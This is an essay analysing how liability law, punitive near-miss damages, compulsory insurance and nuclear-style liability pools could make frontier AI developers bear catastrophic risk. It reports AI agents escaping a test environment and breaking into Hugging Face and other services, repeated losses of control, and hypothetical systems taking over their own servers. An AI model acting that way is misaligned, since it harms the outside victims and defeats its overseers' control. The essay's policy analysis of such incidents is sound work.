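Weil accepts that damages after a near miss do nothing if the catastrophe comes first. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would fail earlier. One might aim only to finish its task, whether or not it got caught. Another might try to take over the servers it runs on and hurt some people before its owners shut it down.

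Weil also pointed out that near misses don't have to be common, or even happen, as long as developers expect them. A company that believes it will probably have a costly near miss before a catastrophe has a reason to prevent both. Filan thought ten such cases would still be much better than one, since awards would vary and some victims would never sue, and Weil agreed.

The kind of danger probably matters a great deal. Developers have already seen AI agents break into other companies' computers and can expect it to happen again. But a terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon might succeed at the first attempt, and a failed attempt might harm nobody who could sue. In that case the developer would never have to pay the $90 billion award.

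### Preventing or hiding the near misses

Weil acknowledges that a developer could also respond to the threat of large awards by preventing near misses without reducing the danger of catastrophe. It might train its systems not to do the particular things that lead to lawsuits, while leaving them just as likely to do something much worse.

Suppose the developer could halve the chance of event A, to once in 200 years, without changing the chance of B. An ideal court would then double the punitive award to $180 billion, to keep the developer's expected payments for B at $900 million a year. But the developer would have only $98 billion left after compensating the victims, so those expected payments would fall to $490 million a year. It would save $410 million a year without making B any less likely.

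Hiding an accident would have the same effect and could be much cheaper. With $90 billion at stake, a developer would have a strong reason to settle quietly with victims, keep poor records or avoid looking for incidents. In principle, a court could correct for this by raising damages when incidents are hard to detect. If half of all near misses stayed hidden, the award for the others would have to double, again to more than the developer could pay. Laws that require developers to report incidents are therefore more useful than larger awards. Reducing damages for companies that report promptly is also more useful, although it would reduce what they pay for the risk.

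### Whether juries could estimate the risk

Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other difficult cases, and the jury to choose a figure within a reasonable range. Juries already award damages for pain and suffering, which nobody can measure precisely. They would only have to decide how much risk this developer should have seen in this system, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Weil argues that their estimates can be very rough as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

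This works for awards that a company can pay in full, but it fails when the correct award is close to everything the company owns. Suppose half of all juries would award $45 billion after event A and the other half $135 billion. The average is the correct $90 billion, but the developer can pay only $98 billion of the larger award. It would therefore pay $71.5 billion on average, so even unbiased juries would charge it too little.

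Reasonable estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe from AI also vary widely, by a factor of about 40 among those in the previous section. Weil answers critics who prefer regulation by pointing out, fairly, that regulators need to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. But a regulator can require a sensible precaution without putting a number on the chance of extinction, while a jury using Weil's formula has to give one.

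### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", which makes it a good test of what near-miss damages would involve.

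The known harm was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, and it found no effect on other customers' models or data (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face also had to pay for an investigation and repairs. By the end of July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), experts estimate that OpenAI's own investigation used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power.

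Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million in computing power for building cyber defences. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Hugging Face had not sued, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

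Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST called OpenAI's "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions an unfair business practice and asked the court to prohibit further unauthorised access. OpenAI said the suit was without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

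California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of any money or profits it gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants.

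Neither lawsuit asks OpenAI to pay for a catastrophe that might have happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for example by including misleading statements to customers, but the penalty would still not depend on how bad the next incident could be. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled out his company over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court had ruled on the state's claims by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

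The case also somewhat supports the worry about hidden incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the losses of control. The others may have been trivial, and the figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. But OpenAI itself says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. An incident with no outside victim would have been much easier to miss or keep quiet. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

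The other known incidents of 2026 raise the same questions. Anthropic found three cases in which its AI had broken into outside systems, and California's complaint describes OpenAI agents reaching a public code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Each affected organisation would have to show its own losses before collecting any near-miss damages.

To win such damages under existing law, Hugging Face would have to sue and prove malice or recklessness. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness", which might meet that standard if a court accepted it. The jury would then have to decide whether preventing this breach would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment.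 If the problem was mostly a configuration mistake, correcting it might do little to reduce the larger danger, and under Weil's formula the breach should carry a smaller share of the damages.

The AIs clearly met three of the conditions in Hanson's formula, since they were agents, could do a wide range of tasks and took things that didn't belong to OpenAI. A jury might also find deception, negligent monitoring and fighting for control. Suppose, for illustration, that the breach cost Hugging Face $10 million, M is again $1 million and F is 3. OpenAI would then owe about $300 million if three conditions were met and about $8 billion if six were.

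Frequent breaches would make Weil's damages easier to pay. If the developer in the worked example had a $10 million breach every year from the same danger as event B, a court could recover B's unpaid cost by awarding $900 million of these damages per breach, which the developer could afford. But the award would be 90 times the compensation, twice the ratio needed after event A. A limit of nine times compensation would reduce the award to $90 million, a tenth of the unpaid cost.

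## What insurers could change and what they exclude

Near-miss damages would make a developer pay an enormous sum once in a long while. A liability insurer instead charges a premium every year and pays the damages its customer owes after an accident. If the premium rises with the risk, the customer starts paying now for an accident that may be decades away.

The customer usually still bears part of the loss. It pays the first part of each claim (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Many policies set a much lower limit for a single error than for the whole year. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim that faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50, because they come from the same breach. Policies also exclude some kinds of harm entirely, such as harm from acts of war. Insurers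 buy cover from reinsurers, which lets them sell larger policies than they could safely sell alone.

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI criticises the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear their costs. If a law like the Illinois bill SB 3444 waived the developer's liability for event A, the insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to charge for covering it.

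### How insurance can weaken or strengthen care

A company insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of it among insured drivers.

However, insurance shifts the reason to prevent accidents from the customer to the insurer. The insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect their work, and refuse to pay if they were grossly negligent. It can also refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard. In the interview *Managing AI Risks*, Josephine Wolff (2026), a professor of cybersecurity policy, gives the example of fire insurers that require sprinklers or smoke detectors. Because most policies last a year, an insurer can update its conditions as technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

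The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that government regulators generally have no special advantage in gathering information and aren't paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

Insurers have sometimes done a lot to improve safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how American laws in the 1910s made employers clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers to their customers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Machines, roads and laws also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in either case came from insurers.

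### A compulsory $10 billion policy

Suppose the law required the developer in the worked example to buy $10 billion of liability insurance, with no deductible and no exclusions. The fair premium is the amount the insurer expects to pay in claims each year, excluding its own costs and profit.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| Insurer pays | $2 billion | $10 billion |
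| Developer pays | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Left with others | Nothing | $890 billion |
| Fair premium per year | $20 million | $10 million |

For event A, the developer's incentive to take care depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, a measure that halves the chance of A will cut the premium by $10 million a year, the same amount it would save an uninsured developer in expected damages. If the premium doesn't depend on the developer's care, the measure saves the developer nothing. A $500 million deductible would restore some of the incentive, because halving the chance of A would then save the developer $2.5 million a year in expected deductible payments, even if the premium stayed the same.

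So for a company that can afford event A and judges the risk correctly, insurance at best leaves the incentive unchanged. It could still help if managers ignore accidents that will probably happen after they leave, because they have to pay the premium every year.

For event B, the policy raises the total that victims can collect from $100 billion to $110 billion. The developer still loses everything a court can reach, and also pays $10 million a year in premiums for B. The $200 million measure that halves the chance of B would save the developer $55 million a year instead of $50 million, so the developer would still decline it. The measure that shrinks the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would still save the developer nothing.

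The insurer has even less reason than the developer to worry about B, because it can lose only $10 billion. Halving the chance of B would save the insurer $5 million a year. In a competitive market, an insurer that required the $200 million measure would probably lose the customer to a rival that charged $5 million more without requiring it.

The policy would change a small developer's incentives much more. If a court could reach only $1 billion, halving the chance of A would save an uninsured company $5 million a year, and halving the chance of B would save it $500,000. With the compulsory policy and accurate premiums, these savings would rise to $10 million and $5.5 million. Trout likewise expects insurance to correct the judgment-proof problem for smaller AI companies but do little about it for the richest ones.

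Event C adds nothing to the premium. California also bars insurers from paying punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay the previous section's near-miss awards itself, and insurance wouldn't weaken their effect.

### What insurers can correct

Trout has tried to work out when insurers reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard. He starts from the point that insurers can improve a company's decisions only if something has already distorted them. If a company would take ideal care without insurance, insurance can't usefully make it more careful.

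Besides insolvency and the race for market share, he points to safety research, which each company pays for in full even though its rivals can copy much of what it learns. A serious accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, yet each company would rather let the others pay to prevent one. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and companies may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster.

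An insurer that covers several developers has no stake in which of them wins the race, and it benefits from a safety technique whichever of them uses it. In the worked example, it would gain $15 million a year from a measure that halved the chances of both A and B for one customer. If the measure also worked for four other similar customers, the total gain would be $75 million a year. A single developer doesn't have this reason to pay for research that helps its rivals.

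Trout expects insurers to add little where a product hurts its buyers, who can already punish the seller by going elsewhere. He sees the most promise in insuring against rare disasters that hurt third parties, because they can't punish the seller this way. One of his examples, written before the attack on Hugging Face, was a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

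He also asks when insurers make a serious effort. People in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases part of its pricing on what it finds.

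Studies of pollution insurance offer some of the most relevant evidence. According to Trout, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it, while insurance for severe accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. This supports his focus on rare disasters. But inspectors understand how tanks leak and can compare many similar ones, and nobody yet knows how to inspect a frontier model for every dangerous tendency.

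Clear liability also matters because an insurer can save money by winning lawsuits as well as by preventing accidents. Trout points out that under negligence, a single insurer covering every developer might oppose a better safeguard, because if one company adopted it, the others could look careless for not doing so. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay for harm regardless of the industry's standards.

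### The case against relying on insurers

Two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think people expect too much of insurers. They accept that insurers work to limit moral hazard, but argue that this mostly repairs a problem insurance creates. In Trout's summary of their argument, one obstacle is that safety research helps an insurer's competitors. If one insurer pays to discover a better safeguard and its customers adopt it, a rival can offer those safer customers a lower premium without paying for the research.

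Trout replies that this happens less when one insurer dominates the market, and cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialist insurers can be quite effective. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI would get a specialist insurer or an ordinary one.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, base their pessimism on cyber insurance, which resembles AI insurance because the technology changes quickly and victims often keep incidents secret. Cyber insurers found it hard to judge how secure a customer was, so they based premiums largely on easily checked facts such as size and industry, and a company that improved its security might save little. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers supplied lawyers who, after a breach, kept outside investigators from sharing their findings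 with the company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurer might owe but made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

In her interview, Wolff contrasts AI disasters with self-driving car accidents. Car insurers hear about nearly every crash and can study thousands of them to find out which software or road markings cause trouble, but rare malfunctions don't provide such data. It can also be hard to tell whether AI was involved at all, for instance when someone uses it to write malicious software. She doubts that an AI catastrophe is imminent and favours incident reporting, testing and audits.

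Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout adds that an insurer can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it deliberately, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He accepts the criticism about lawyers and thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability can solve that problem.

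His reply is persuasive for accidents like A. Multi-factor authentication works against common attacks, and insurers learned its value by paying many claims. They can't learn about event B that way. He thinks insurers with enough money at stake would model such disasters in advance, as nuclear insurers did, whose estimates were more accurate than the government's, as an earlier section described. But nuclear engineers already knew a good deal about how a reactor could fail.

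If insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they can still base premiums on a company's size and activity. Like the chip tax discussed earlier, such premiums might discourage dangerous work, but they would give developers no reason to adopt any particular safeguard.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Overconfident companies are the least likely to buy enough insurance, so Trout wants the law to require it. He warns against requiring many companies to buy modest policies of around $100 million for all kinds of AI harm. Several insurers would compete to sell these policies, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it, and wait to learn from claims what to charge. The largest AI companies wouldn't buy from outside insurers.

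Geistfeld notes that liability insurers often pay for routine injuries that the victims' own health insurers already cover. Companies pass on the cost of liability insurance through higher prices, so customers pay for both policies.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The insurer could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure.

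A $2 billion policy would pay for the whole of event A and 0.2% of event B. Trout's case for it therefore depends less on paying victims of the worst disasters than on creating an insurer with a strong interest in preventing smaller ones. He expects precautions against smaller disasters to reduce the larger dangers too, where the risks are related. This may be right for an agent that escapes control, since the same safeguards might stop both a small break-in and a disastrous one. But the policy would not encourage measures that matter only in the largest disasters, such as an emergency plan that would limit the harm from event B but not from event A.

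He would also ban developers from using pure captives. A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures, and Google and Microsoft already have them. If the developer in the example met its $10 billion requirement through a captive, the developer's owners would still bear the whole loss from event A. For a rich company this avoids moral hazard altogether, unlike ordinary insurance. But the captive's managers would answer to the developer, so they would be badly placed to challenge its judgement and would have no reason to fund research for its rivals. The ban makes sense only if outside scrutiny is worth more than the incentive a captive preserves, which might not be true for event A if the developer understands its own risks.

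Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The AI developers would insure one another, pay premiums according to their risks, and get back any money left over. They have most of the expertise, so they could lend engineers to the mutual, and each would want the others to be careful. American nuclear operators formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited on this model. Trout thinks the government could encourage developers simply by making clear that it wouldn't oppose the plan. Federal law already exempts insurers from many competition rules, but a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a company.

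If developers failed to form one, he would have the government force insurers to offer the cover through a joint underwriting association. He expects this to cost developers more and prevent accidents somewhat less effectively.

A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members. Suppose five companies like the one in the example each paid the fair premium of $30 million a year for $10 billion of cover. A single event A would cost the mutual more than 13 years of their combined premiums. The mutual would need a lot of capital from the start, substantial reinsurance, or the right to bill its members after an accident. Trout accepts that pooling doesn't spread this kind of risk well, and relies instead on the incentive to prevent losses.

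A mutual might also be reluctant to demand expensive precautions. If all five members disliked the $200 million measure against event B, they would have little reason to impose it on themselves, since it would save the mutual only $5 million a year for each company. An outside insurer with a monopoly could insist on the measure, because developers could not buy cover elsewhere, but the insurer would gain no more from doing so than the mutual would.

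Trout has a financial interest in this market. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research and he finished it before joining. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, who founded AIUC, describes market solutions as "essential" for steering AI well. Compulsory insurance for AI would probably be good for AIUC's business, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the argument, much of which concerns how insurance can fail.

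### What cover exists in 2026

Most insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they never considered when they set the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. American courts tend to side with the customer when the wording is ambiguous. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI problems seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots.

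Existing policies may not cover everything a developer might do. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damage to physical property. Insurance for technology errors covers faulty products or services, such as an AI agent that puts a bug into a customer's code. A few cyber policies might pay if an AI system weakened someone's security. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's internal testing, so it could well fall outside all of these policies.

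Insurers have begun to exclude AI, but accounts differ on how far this has gone. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, announced exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Wolff said in April 2026 that most insurers had not excluded AI from general liability policies and had seen few AI claims. Trout had written three months earlier that losses were mounting. Both could be right, since a few expensive lawsuits might alarm insurers without producing many claims.

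Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If event A were a two-day failure of payment systems, an ordinary policy might pay nothing, and the developer would then owe the full $2 billion itself.

Insurers offer the largest developers only small amounts of cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 15% of event A. Trout writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can buy enough insurance, because insurers are "balking" at multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies. These lawsuits concern harms far smaller than the disasters experts warn about. Anthropic has agreed to pay authors more than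 $1 billion to settle one of them, over copyright, and Wolff says insurers are responsible for many of the legal costs.

Insurers told Trout they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million unless the government intervenes or developers form a mutual. At 6% to 10%, the $10 billion policy would cost $600 million to $1 billion a year, at least 20 times the fair premium in the example. Insurers would charge this much partly because they don't know the chance of a claim, which the example assumes.

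Such a premium would be close to the $900 million a year of event B's expected cost that the developer does not bear. But the insurer would keep the money and still owe victims no more than $10 billion. Unless safer developers paid much less, the premium might reduce the amount of risky work a developer does without giving it a reason to do that work more safely.

The amount the whole industry could pay is also limited. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Event B would use up nearly all of it, leaving very little for claims from fires, storms and car crashes.

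Insurance specifically for AI is appearing, much of it for companies that sell or use AI agents. Trout lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups competing with AIUC. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI will shrink older markets such as car insurance and create new ones for AI agents and cybersecurity, which would give established insurers a reason to sell AI insurance too.

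The report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sets out what larger policies would require. The team includes people from AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, although not every author endorses every claim. They want insurers to share data on incidents, agree on safety standards and model possible catastrophes. They also warn that underwriters may be complacent. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

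The same report gives several reasons to expect larger claims, including lawsuits over deaths and the April 2026 arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

The report advises ordinary insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at one of these suppliers. This would protect the insurers from bankruptcy, but businesses that rely on a faulty model would have to recover their losses from its developer, whose own insurance is already too small. Their contracts with the developer might also prevent them from recovering anything.

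Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the most extreme risks, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money if a defined disaster happened. A $5 billion policy would cover the losses from event A but only 0.5% of those from event B.

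## Losses larger than one company can pay

A nuclear accident could also cost far more than the company responsible owns. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. At first, the government promised to pay for damage beyond what private insurers would cover. In 1975, Congress began replacing that promise with a pool that makes every reactor operator help pay for an accident at any reactor.

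### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a reactor's operator takes on all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

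| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A group of private insurers | $500 million |
| Operators' pool | All operators, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | All operators, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Beyond the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

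Insurance for a nuclear site costs an average of $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the $500 million it covers, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested for AI catastrophes. The $500 million limit applies to the whole life of a site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the policies.

Operators pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount. If their losses exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further help but doesn't specify where the money would come from.

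The operator at fault pays the same amount per reactor as all the others. An operator with one reactor would owe the public about $166 million for causing an accident that did $16 billion of damage. The operator at fault would also lose the reactor, and the Commission could shut down any others it ran. These losses probably do more to make operators careful than the Act does.

The largest payments so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. So the system can pay quickly for a fairly small accident, but the operators' pool has never had to pay.

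### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's nuclear liability law, passed in 1961, also makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable, but it does not cap the operator's liability. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The law had required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

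Japanese law excuses nuclear operators from liability after an exceptionally severe natural disaster, but the government did not apply this exception. It also kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy and created a public body to fund compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay this money over decades without interest. In 2012, the government put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for a majority of the voting rights. Shareholders kept their shares, which lost most of their value.

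TEPCO's liability was unlimited in law, but in practice how much it paid depended on what the government was willing to let happen to the company. Victims received far more than TEPCO could have paid alone. The other operators had to help pay for TEPCO's accident, as they would have in the United States, but they learned this only afterwards, so they'd had no financial reason to check whether TEPCO was prepared for a tsunami.

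Liability for an American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because operators would pay into the pool once for each damaged reactor. If the accident did as much harm as Fukushima, Congress would have to decide who bore the remaining $42 billion or more.

### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar law for frontier developers. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected.

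Developers would be strictly liable for these events, although they could argue that a victim had caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses that used its model. Trout expects this to reduce legal costs and let insurers commit more money to each developer. The law would cap each developer's liability well above what the developer could pay alone and require it to buy insurance.

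He defends the cap on the grounds that bankruptcy limits liability anyway and that insurance would be unaffordable without one. He also doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to do less AI work.

Suppose the law set the cap at $200 billion and the developer in the worked example could insure the full amount at a fair price. Its premium for event B would be $200 million a year, twice what it now expects to pay in damages. Victims would receive $200 billion instead of $100 billion. But the developer would still not buy the $200 million measure that halves the chance of B, because it would save only $100 million a year in premiums. The measure would pay for itself only if the cap were above $400 billion. A higher cap can therefore make a developer more careful if it makes some available precaution worth buying.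 A larger obstacle is that $200 billion is hundreds of times more than insurers have been willing to consider.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Operators in the nuclear liability pool pay about 1% of the cost of a large accident for each of the pool's 95 reactors. A similar pool for frontier AI would have only a handful of developers, so each would have to pay a much larger share.

Reactors are also easier to insure than frontier models, which change every few months. Engineers know how reactors fail, and each one stays in one place under a government licence. Even so, Trout finds that nuclear insurers have not substantially raised the most they will cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Private insurers may be just as slow to increase their cover for AI.

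Unlike a nuclear reactor, a model can be copied by anyone once its developer publishes the weights. Under exclusive liability, the developer would be responsible for catastrophes caused by people it had never heard of, while a business that carelessly modified the model would owe victims nothing. This might make the developer think harder before publishing, but it would remove the business's reason to be careful. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That argument is more convincing for an agent that escapes control than for a model that a business has deliberately altered.

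Size thresholds also cause problems. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the operators' pool, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of liability insurance. Its total liability would be capped at $560 million, and the federal government would pay any damages between the two amounts. An AI law that covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation could similarly leave out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

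Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy because it protects the nuclear industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims have a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, and both can be right. The industry considers the cap a condition for building any new reactor, so the cap is presumably worth a lot to it.

Whether a cap would subsidise an AI developer depends on how much the developer could pay without one. If the law copied the $16.3 billion nuclear cap, the developer in the example would expect to pay $16.3 million a year for event B instead of $100 million, a subsidy of almost $84 million a year. A $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance would make the developer pay more than it would with no cap. Other people would still bear $800 million a year of expected harm, compared with $900 million under ordinary liability.

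### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that frontier developers share residual liability, the part of a loss that the company at fault cannot pay. He based the idea on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the customers of a bankrupt insurer. The company at fault would normally pay everything it could before the other developers paid anything, unlike an operator under Price-Anderson.

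Friedman thinks the simplest way to keep each company careful is to make its rivals contribute only after it goes bankrupt. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery or let a reckless buyer acquire its technology. Lawmakers could instead make rivals contribute once damages reached a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company could pay, or let an official decide when rivals must contribute. Any of these would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, so he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans the company must repay and denying it government grants.

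Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman's formula could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, charges banks using a formula based on several measures of risk. Friedman's formula would be simple to apply, but it mostly measures size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

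Suppose five companies like the one in the example each have $100 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing event B. If any one of them caused it, all five would pay $100 billion each. Victims would receive $500 billion, half of their losses instead of a tenth. But all five companies would go bankrupt, and each company's yearly chance of bankruptcy from event B would rise from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

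The pool would not change what a developer saves by reducing its own risk. Halving its chance of B would still save it $50 million a year, so it would still reject the $200 million measure. But each of its four rivals would also save $50 million, for a combined saving of $250 million. If all five contributed $40 million a year, each would gain $10 million. If one refused, the other four would have to contribute $50 million each and would gain nothing. Each company would therefore be tempted to let the others pay.

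The pool works much better for safety research that every company can use. If a new technique halved the chance of B at all five companies, each would save $250 million a year. One developer would then have good reason to spend $200 million a year on the technique and give it to its rivals. Without the pool, the technique would save that developer only $50 million a year.

Rivals would also gain from a measure that limited the damage from B. If it cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, each of the four rivals would pay $25 billion instead of $100 billion. This would be worth a combined $300 million a year to them, but the company causing the harm would still gain nothing.

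### Whether rivals would watch each other

The nuclear industry gives some reason to think companies can supervise each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When one company ignored its warnings, the Institute raised them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout reports that the chief executive and chief operating officer were removed as a result.

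Electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they lost little by showing each other how their plants worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would probably need independent inspectors who could examine a company's systems without passing its secrets to its rivals.

Cooperating companies could also collude, calling an agreement a safety measure when its real purpose was to keep prices high or keep out newcomers. Friedman expects that genuine safety agreements would survive American competition law, which lets courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Exempting only agreements that a regulator had reviewed would be safer than a general exemption. Even then, all five companies would have a reason to help the one at fault defeat its victims in court, because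 each would save money if the victims lost.

Sharing liability could also be unfair to careful companies. If one of the five had no chance of causing event B, it would still expect to pay $400 million a year for the other four. It might leave the industry, and the pool would then lose a careful member and its money.

If each company's payment for a rival's accident were capped at $20 billion, the four rivals could survive event B, but victims would receive only $180 billion. Each rival would also save only $10 million a year if the developer halved its risk. The five companies' combined saving would fall from $250 million to $90 million, so they would no longer gain by sharing the cost of the $200 million measure.

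The plan also depends on courts finding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. A company that expected to win in court would have little reason to worry about its own accidents or anyone else's.

### A fee on each training run

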